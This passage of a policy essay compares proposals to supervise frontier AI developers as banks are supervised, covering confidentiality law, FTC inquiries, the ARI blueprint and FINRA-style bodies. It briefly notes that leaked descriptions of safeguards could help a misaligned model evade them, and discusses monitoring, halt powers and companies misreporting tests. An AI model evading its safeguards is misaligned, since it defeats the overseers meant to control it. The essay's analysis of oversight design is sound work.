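SB 53, in the text published by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports, employees' reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. Before the state passes an incident or employee report to another body, it must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California can exempt a report only from its own records law, so the federal Freedom of Information Act would apply to any copy sent to a federal agency. That act's exemption for confidential business information would probably cover most of the report, but the agency would decide.

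New York's rule goes further. Under the amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a report stays exempt even after the regulator passes it to another government body. The regulator may consider the same risks as in California but doesn't have to. The exemption also appears to cite the wrong section. It covers summaries that developers file under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as lawmakers intended.

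The EU's confidentiality rule covers the most people. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Exceptions include revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Companies may still use secrecy to obstruct officials, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade secrecy claims as a real difficulty for enforcing the Act.

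None of these provisions protects legal privilege as 1828(x) does. An exemption from public records requests doesn't necessarily stop a litigant from subpoenaing the state, or from arguing that the developer waived its privilege by filing. This hardly matters yet, because a developer can easily leave legal advice out of a short summary. It would matter if officials could demand the full assessment and the underlying emails, since lawyers often comment on drafts of such documents.

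In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice protects advice from independent lawyers but not from a company's own lawyers. If the court applied the same rule to AI, the Commission could read much of what a developer's in-house lawyers had written.

### Would staff stop writing down their doubts?

A safety researcher who expects a regulator to read her messages might raise her doubts in person instead. The supervisor would then get a file that omits them, and the company would lose a record that its own managers needed. The problem extends beyond minutes written for examiners to drafts and chat messages, where doubts usually appear first.

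No one seems to have measured this effect well. The 1992 court reasoned without data about how people behave. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, but it doesn't show whether they also write less honestly.

Developers' employees already know that prosecutors or people suing the company may obtain their messages and quote them in public. A supervisor who reads in confidence may therefore make them only slightly more guarded. This argument fails if the supervisor passes whatever it finds to prosecutors, so staff would need to know when it may do so.

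The law could also discourage silence by requiring risk staff to record serious disagreements, as the OCC's guidelines do at large banks, and by barring officials from treating a recorded doubt as proof of wrongdoing. Similarly, US pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers' staff might accept such terms, although a company has more to lose from a frank report than a pilot does.

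### Theft and exposed safeguards

A security breach at a supervisor can reduce what it learns from firms afterwards, even when it has the legal power to demand the information. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had accessed highly sensitive information about banks' finances through its email system. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then cut back the information they sent the agency electronically.

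States have also been careless with confidential information. Evidence in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, a 2021 Supreme Court case, showed that California's attorney general had accidentally posted online nearly 2,000 confidential forms about charities' donors.

Disclosing an AI developer's papers could do more damage than disclosing a list of donors. Charnock and colleagues warn that a description of a company's safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend) evade them. Figures on how a company divides its computing power could reveal a new training run to competitors well before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish some details only after a short delay, and round off or summarise computing figures.

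For the most dangerous material, officials could read the papers at the company's offices and take no copies, so the government would have none for hackers to steal. But the company could see which pages interested the officials, and the officials couldn't easily check a year later whether a document had changed. The supervisor could reduce the second problem by keeping a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file.

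Redaction works best for technical details that an official doesn't need, such as the exact wording that defeats a filter. It works badly if the company alone decides what to remove. METR reads the removed passages and judges the reasons for removing each one, and this practice would suit a supervisor too.

### Secrecy that protects the supervisor

Keeping findings confidential hides a supervisor's honest mistakes as well as the favouritism towards companies described earlier. In banking, the public usually learns of these problems only after a bank fails. The Federal Reserve published its own review of Silicon Valley Bank in April 2023, along with confidential letters it had sent the bank. US law also requires an inspector general to review bank failures that cost the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million.

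An AI supervisor would need a different trigger, because a developer can have a serious failure of control and stay in business. The law could require an independent review after any incident above some level of harm, and publication of the relevant findings after a year or two.

Anonymised annual reports, which California and New York require, are of limited use because there are so few large developers. Readers could often guess which company a detailed report described, and a report vague enough to prevent this would reveal very little. The supervisor could avoid this problem by publishing statistics about its own work, such as how many findings it issued, how many remained open and how long companies took to fix them. The New York Fed published figures like these for its largest banks, as described earlier, without identifying any of them.

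### What the US Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, protects companies as well as people, but it limits demands for documents much less than entry to a building. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the FTC demand reports from companies without a warrant or any evidence of a new offence. The demand had to be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its purpose. This is settled law, so Congress or a state could very probably give an AI supervisor the power to demand risk assessments and board papers.

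A company must have a chance to object before it is punished for refusing access. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), when it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand.

Officials who want to enter a company's offices against its wishes usually need a warrant. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), they can get one without suspecting a particular offence if they chose the company under a neutral inspection plan. "Closely regulated" industries are an exception to the warrant requirement, but in *Patel* the court counted only four: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards. AI development has no comparable history of regulation, so a law that relied on this exception would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

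Banking isn't among the four either, but banks depend on government charters and deposit insurance, and few people would dispute that the government can make examination a condition of both. AI developers need neither, so it is an open question whether a government could make them accept permanent examiners in their offices. The legal basis for regular document demands is strong.

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court for the western states blocked a California rule that required online companies to write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give those reports to the state on request. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they treated categories of content such as hate speech.

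A developer could use these cases to argue that the state can't make it write down its opinion of catastrophic risk. The argument looks fairly weak, because both rules concerned lawful but disfavoured speech. In *NetChoice* the court accepted that requiring businesses to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be permissible. The Supreme Court has not settled how far this reasoning protects a law like SB 53. A power to read documents a company has already written for itself would be safer from such a challenge, since it compels no new opinions.

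### The FTC's inquiry as a contrast

The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 inquiry shows how an investigation differs from supervision. The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can issue civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents, written answers and testimony. According to the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*, the FTC has authorised its staff to use these demands in non-public investigations of AI products, though the commissioners still control when each one goes out. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand, and if the company refuses to comply, the agency has to go to court.

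The FTC's inquiry began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency sent its first known demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October, three months after the Hugging Face attack. Each was about 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By early November it had not announced any legal action or a date for the testimony (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*).

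The FTC can demand documents and question people that no state AI regulator can reach under its AI law, but it has to connect its questions to possible harm to consumers. If a developer told customers that it monitored all its agents when it monitored only half, the FTC could treat that as deception. It would have more difficulty justifying questions about a model that no customer had used and no advertisement had mentioned, even if it was the developer's most dangerous model.

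The FTC also has a power that comes closer to supervision. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions for a study with no specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC has used it to ask seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, about chatbots' effects on children. It could run a similar study of internal AI models without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. But each study covers a chosen subject, so it wouldn't give officials the ongoing knowledge of one company that bank examiners build up.

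The 2026 inquiry also includes METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents, according to Infobae. The FTC has said it will send demands to more organisations, and METR has no equivalent of the bank examination privilege. Developers may therefore tell outside evaluators less, unless lawmakers give evaluators' papers similar protection.

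## Proposals to supervise AI developers as banks are supervised

The FTC can question AI companies about possible harm to consumers, but it has no continuing duty to know how any of them works. Several proposals would give that duty to officials, outside evaluators or a new industry-funded body. A forerunner, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), called for registration and reporting requirements that would let regulators see what developers were building.

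### Wills's argument

Many of the most serious risks from AI are still speculative, so strict rules written now could stop useful work and miss the real dangers. Wills thinks supervision suits this situation because officials can learn how the companies work before deciding how strict to be. He points out that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power, and food and drug safety, where companies also know more than their regulators and mistakes can do great harm.

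*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* also argues that frontier AI meets its condition for using supervision, because no other form of regulation would work. This claim is harder to defend, because Illinois won't require independent audits until 2028 and nobody yet knows how well a law based on audits would work.

Wills proposes that lawmakers ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. This would make AI developers more like banks, which need a charter. It might also give officials a firmer legal basis for working inside a developer's offices, although a court would first have to uphold the ban.

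Supervisors would start with regular reports on the company's activities, safeguards and test results. They could then ask for more documents, interview staff at all levels and observe internal meetings. They would also learn about new capabilities the company had not announced and how its staff used its own models.

At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. They could also stagger a release to give institutions that public safety depends on time to prepare.

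Wills concedes that supervisors might make arbitrary decisions, defer to companies that pay far better than the government, or use their powers too aggressively. Companies might not know how to comply, and hackers would have a new target. The agency could also take on so many duties that it neglected the worst risks. He doesn't consider any of these problems fatal, but says a lot depends on whom the agency hires.

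### Year-round attention to a few companies

A later essay that builds on Wills's work argues that a dedicated team of supervisors should follow each developer all year. Preparing for an official who may ask for anything is harder than learning to satisfy a fixed set of reporting requirements. Tests tied to a release could also miss the most dangerous period, when a company is using its best models for its own research.

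Supervision of this kind is expensive, so it makes sense only where failures do great damage and there are few companies to watch. The essay counts 54 nuclear power plants in the United States, eight banking groups under the fullest form of Federal Reserve supervision, and three to six companies at the frontier of AI. It concedes that governments may watch banks and nuclear plants so closely for political reasons, such as public fear of nuclear accidents. If so, these precedents are weaker evidence that AI needs the same supervision.

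The essay treats permanent on-site offices as secondary, because AI supervisors, unlike nuclear inspectors, would have few physical processes to check. The exception is a test that needs the model's weights, which officials should run at the company's offices so that no copy leaves the building. The essay may slightly undervalue working on site, since bank examiners seem to learn a little more there.

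*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also proposes that the law focus on large developers, not on particular models or their uses. This approach suits internal deployment because many of the important decisions are about the company's staff, permissions and monitoring.

### ARI's blueprint and its fictional company

Under the blueprint that ARI published in August 2026, a federal team modelled on the Federal Reserve's would examine each developer. The blueprint covers companies that have started training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would include well-funded start-ups with few sales, which California's filing duty does not cover.

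Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but the frameworks would have to meet minimum federal standards. They would cover five areas: weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, automated AI research, and loss of control. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as the science improved, but could never accept a lower margin of safety than before.

ARI wants officials to test the models as well as examine the companies. Officials can learn from a test that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing about it, and from an examination that the company never ran the test.

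Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* shows how bank-style supervision might work at an invented company, Unicorn AI. A permanent team of 10 to 12 examiners works at the company and can read internal test results and records of who raised which concern with whom. Because the examiners are there every day, they notice that an evaluation that used to take six weeks now takes two, and know to ask why.

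Unicorn tells the government about a new model 45 days before its own staff start using it, and a separate federal team gets 30 days to test it. The testers find that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn thought. The lead examiner sends Unicorn a letter and gives it seven days to respond, and Unicorn holds the model back while it adds safeguards. The dispute takes a few weeks and never becomes public.

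In this reference's invented example, this timetable would have told officials about the new model 45 days before the developer's engineers got it, whereas California might have heard 79 days after they did. The examiners would probably also have seen that the head of safety had asked for a delay and been refused.

Neither the blueprint nor the scenario mentions board minutes. This is odd because the design is based on the Federal Reserve, whose examiners read the minutes of every board meeting. ARI's examiners could therefore learn that the safety team had raised a concern but not whether the directors heard it. Lawmakers could easily fix this by adding board papers to the list of records.

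Developers would also file confidential figures every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, including the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person checks. They would have to report a major change within four business days. A company could inflate the share of output checked by having people approve work they had barely read, so ARI also wants to know whether reviewers had enough time and information to judge the work. In the scenario, the examiners write their own estimates each quarter, and a large gap between their figures and Unicorn's would prompt questions.

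In an emergency, senior officials could order a halt to a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent. Accredited private firms could eventually take over some of the examinations, but only the government could impose penalties. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

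### Evaluators instead of officials

Leicht wants to place outside evaluators inside developers, where they would read internal Slack messages, look through logs and ask to speak to executives. He thinks having government staff do this would be too intrusive, and compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's involvement in private companies.

He also worries that the White House, Treasury, Pentagon and Commerce Department might all want to control AI policy, and that expertise built up in one of them could go to waste if another won. Independent evaluators could work for whichever one took charge.

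Leicht would prefer a law, but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. For now, he would have the White House tell developers that it expects them to admit evaluators. If something looked wrong, a senior official would phone the company's chief executive. He admits that governing by phone call is objectionable, but expects companies to comply because they want to protect their stock market listings and their relationship with the administration.

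This is probably the quickest of the proposals to start and the easiest to lose, because a later president's staff might never make the phone calls it relies on. A company couldn't appeal against such a call. The proposal's success would also depend heavily on whether anyone in government listened to the evaluators.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an outside supervisor who can stop a system. Developers would first publish who inside the company can halt a model, then sign contracts giving an outsider that power, and a law would later make the arrangement binding. The paper notes that bank supervision also began by agreement and only later became law. Developers would also publish how long building a system takes and how long checking it takes, to show whether the checking was falling behind.

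### A FINRA for AI

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an organization for AI developers similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. Brokers must belong to FINRA, the industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it.

The new body's staff would audit developers from the choice of training data to the monitoring of released models. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone used it, including the developer's own staff. The body could order extra tests or stricter monitoring, while a federal agency built out of CAISI would handle suspensions and large fines. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

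Thomas hopes to prevent capture mainly through the choice of directors. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and a new independent member would need majority support from both groups. The federal agency could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the industry's version was inadequate, which would give companies a reason to write a serious rule themselves.

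Each developer would also name safety officers, who would sit on a joint committee with direct access to the body's board. The officers might need a licence to sign off tests. This could protect them better than a promise from their employer, because an officer told to approve a bad test could reply that she would lose her licence.

Google proposed its own version in June 2026 and called it a "FARO". In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and said he wanted it running by the end of the year. Both want the rules to cover foreign models. Thomas agrees, but wouldn't let foreign companies vote on the rules.

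The same month, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) says the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the government's inconsistent decisions.

Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that industry bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says the success of a FINRA-style regulator will depend on details of its design. Those details may be easy to change. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, but Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance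 Rules* (2026) reports that in November FINRA asked the SEC to allow an industry majority. If the report is right, Congress should write into law that any AI body's board must have an independent majority.

A private body would also need its own secrecy rules, and Congress would have to give developers that share legal advice with it the same protection that banks have when they share legal advice with their supervisors.

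### OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House

OpenAI and Anthropic also published federal proposals in June. OpenAI says governments need to see how frontier capabilities are evolving, and wants CAISI to be the main federal institution for AI safety. Under its plan, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but could not block a release. The evaluations would not cover a model that OpenAI kept for its own staff. The plan would also make the main parts of the state laws federal law and override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

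Anthropic's June paper would use a combination of financial thresholds to decide which companies count as frontier developers, according to Thomas. An earlier Anthropic proposal relied mostly on transparency. Anthropic wanted developers to name an officer responsible for their safety framework, confirm before releasing a model that they had put the framework into practice, and keep old versions for at least five years. These duties would not create a supervisor, though they would give one useful things to check.

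The Treasury plan seems to have lost momentum. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, Bessent told a House committee that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture" (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

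The White House accord followed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on models, internal teams that check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee that reads the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems. This structure resembles a bank's three lines model, but no supervisor reads the results. As of 30 October, the accord was still voluntary. The administration's Super Intelligence Force was meeting for the first time that week to discuss how existing laws could apply to AI.

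The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require transparency reports, independent audits and incident reports, and would create an emergency power. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart". The bill would override state law in three areas.

### How the designs differ

| | Wills | ARI | Leicht | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Government supervisors | Federal team for each developer; private firms may help later | Outside evaluators working for the government | Staff of an industry-funded body |
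| Which papers | Internal documents and risk assessments | Test results, records of concerns raised, quarterly figures on automation | Slack messages and logs | Records of data selection, training and monitoring |
| Access to board and staff | Interviews at all levels; some meetings | Regular meetings with the safety team; board not mentioned | Conversations with executives on request | Safety officers can go directly to the body's board |
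| Power to act | Delay or change a release; revoke a licence | Penalties; 72-hour emergency orders | None; the government decides | Extra tests and monitoring; agency can suspend models and impose large fines |
| Funding | Not set out in his summary | Dedicated federal funding; developers' fees pay private firms | Not settled | Levy on providers of computing power |

### No agreed measure of danger

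AI examiners would have no measure comparable to a bank's capital figure, so opponents can fairly say that many findings would be matters of opinion. The dispute at Unicorn AI shows the problem, although ARI presents it as a success. Unicorn's tests placed the model just below the danger threshold, while the federal testers' tools placed it above. A third team with better tools might have found the model more dangerous still.

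Supporters reply that this uncertainty favours supervision, because supervisors can change their approach as the science improves, while a fixed rule would preserve today's poor measures. Supervisors can also hold a company to its own published thresholds, as ARI proposes, and check its claims against its own records. Under ARI's proposal, lessons from individual disputes would then become standards for all developers.

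This reply works well when a company has broken a promise or misreported a test, but less well when an honest company and its examiners disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. ARI says the company should then stop development or deployment until the dispute is resolved, but sets no deadline. An ordinary disagreement could therefore stop a model for longer than an emergency order, which must go before a court within three days. The law should set a deadline and allow a quick appeal in ordinary disputes too.

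### Scarce experts

A bank-style system might need between 50 examiners (10 at each of five developers) and 240 (20 at each of 12). In ARI's scenario, Unicorn is the twelfth company and has 10 to 12 examiners. The New York Fed had about 21 people covering each of its largest banks. The estimate excludes lawyers, managers and the separate teams that would test models.

Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for what a good AI engineer costs. If every examiner earned that much, their pay would total between $50 million and $240 million a year. Most would earn less, since many would be auditors or lawyers. The higher figure is about 13% of what the Federal Reserve spent on supervision in 2019, but 16 times CAISI's $15 million budget. The think tank Third Way, in *Check Before Launch*, already considers that budget too small to assess models reliably.

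A supervisor would find it harder to recruit staff than to secure funding. Bullock (2026) thinks governments probably can't match private salaries but could improve how they hire. He notes that UK AISI has ten times the funding of its US counterpart. Wills hopes that the chance to make important decisions will attract good people. Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million, and this is one of his main reasons for preferring a private body.

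The supervisor wouldn't need an AI researcher for every task. An experienced bank examiner could notice that a board summary left out a warning in the full assessment, though she would need help to judge whether the warning was right. A new agency might also hire its experts from developers' safety teams and groups like METR, which would weaken the teams whose work it was supposed to read.

### Discretion and political misuse

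Opponents also fear that a hostile or corrupt government would abuse these powers. An administration could delay a model because the company's chief executive had criticised the president, or treat a friendly company leniently, and confidentiality would make either hard to prove. Thomas points out that a president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so making the supervisor formally independent would not solve the problem.

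Eastland and Cook report that Anthropic and OpenAI both said the government's actions against their models in the summer of 2026 were excessive for the safety problems officials had found. Dean Ball, who used to work in the White House, argues that the government's voluntary testing has become a compulsory approval system whose criteria nobody knows (SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*).

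ARI uses the same events to argue for a law. It says the government is already delaying models without having published criteria for doing so, so a supervisor with limited powers and a duty to go to court would be an improvement. Ball would instead have government-certified auditors check whether each developer follows its own framework. Thomas relies on a board whose members the president can't remove, but the federal agency he proposes could still veto candidates for the board and would have to approve the board's rules and budget.

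Courts and written criteria would help more with formal orders than with informal pressure, which makes up much of supervision. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by letting supervisors read almost anything but halt a model only on a few listed grounds. One agency would still hold both powers, which would avoid the split that weakened thrift supervision in the 1980s.

### Burden, delay and competition

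Major models come out about every 110 days, so the 45 days' notice in ARI's scenario would take up about 40% of the time between releases. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, said a strong new Chinese model in July was the result of America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models. Paying for examiners could also burden smaller developers more than large ones. Ten examiners at $1 million each would cost a new developer 10% of what it spends on training if its training budget were $100 million a year, but would cost a company that spends billions less than 1%.

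Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Bessent's remark about capture reflects a similar fear. A FINRA-style body is particularly vulnerable to this because its members help write the rules, although Thomas would let the government decide who must join.

Supporters answer that only a handful of rich companies would have to comply, and that a catastrophe would cost far more than compliance. Evidence from banking offers some support, since banks that received extra supervisory attention did not grow more slowly or earn less, although banking moves much more slowly than AI development.

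Most of the delay would come from requiring approval before a model is used. Officials can read board papers, question risk staff and receive incident reports without delaying any model. A government worried about competition could start with this access and require testing only when its examiners have a specific reason for concern about a model.
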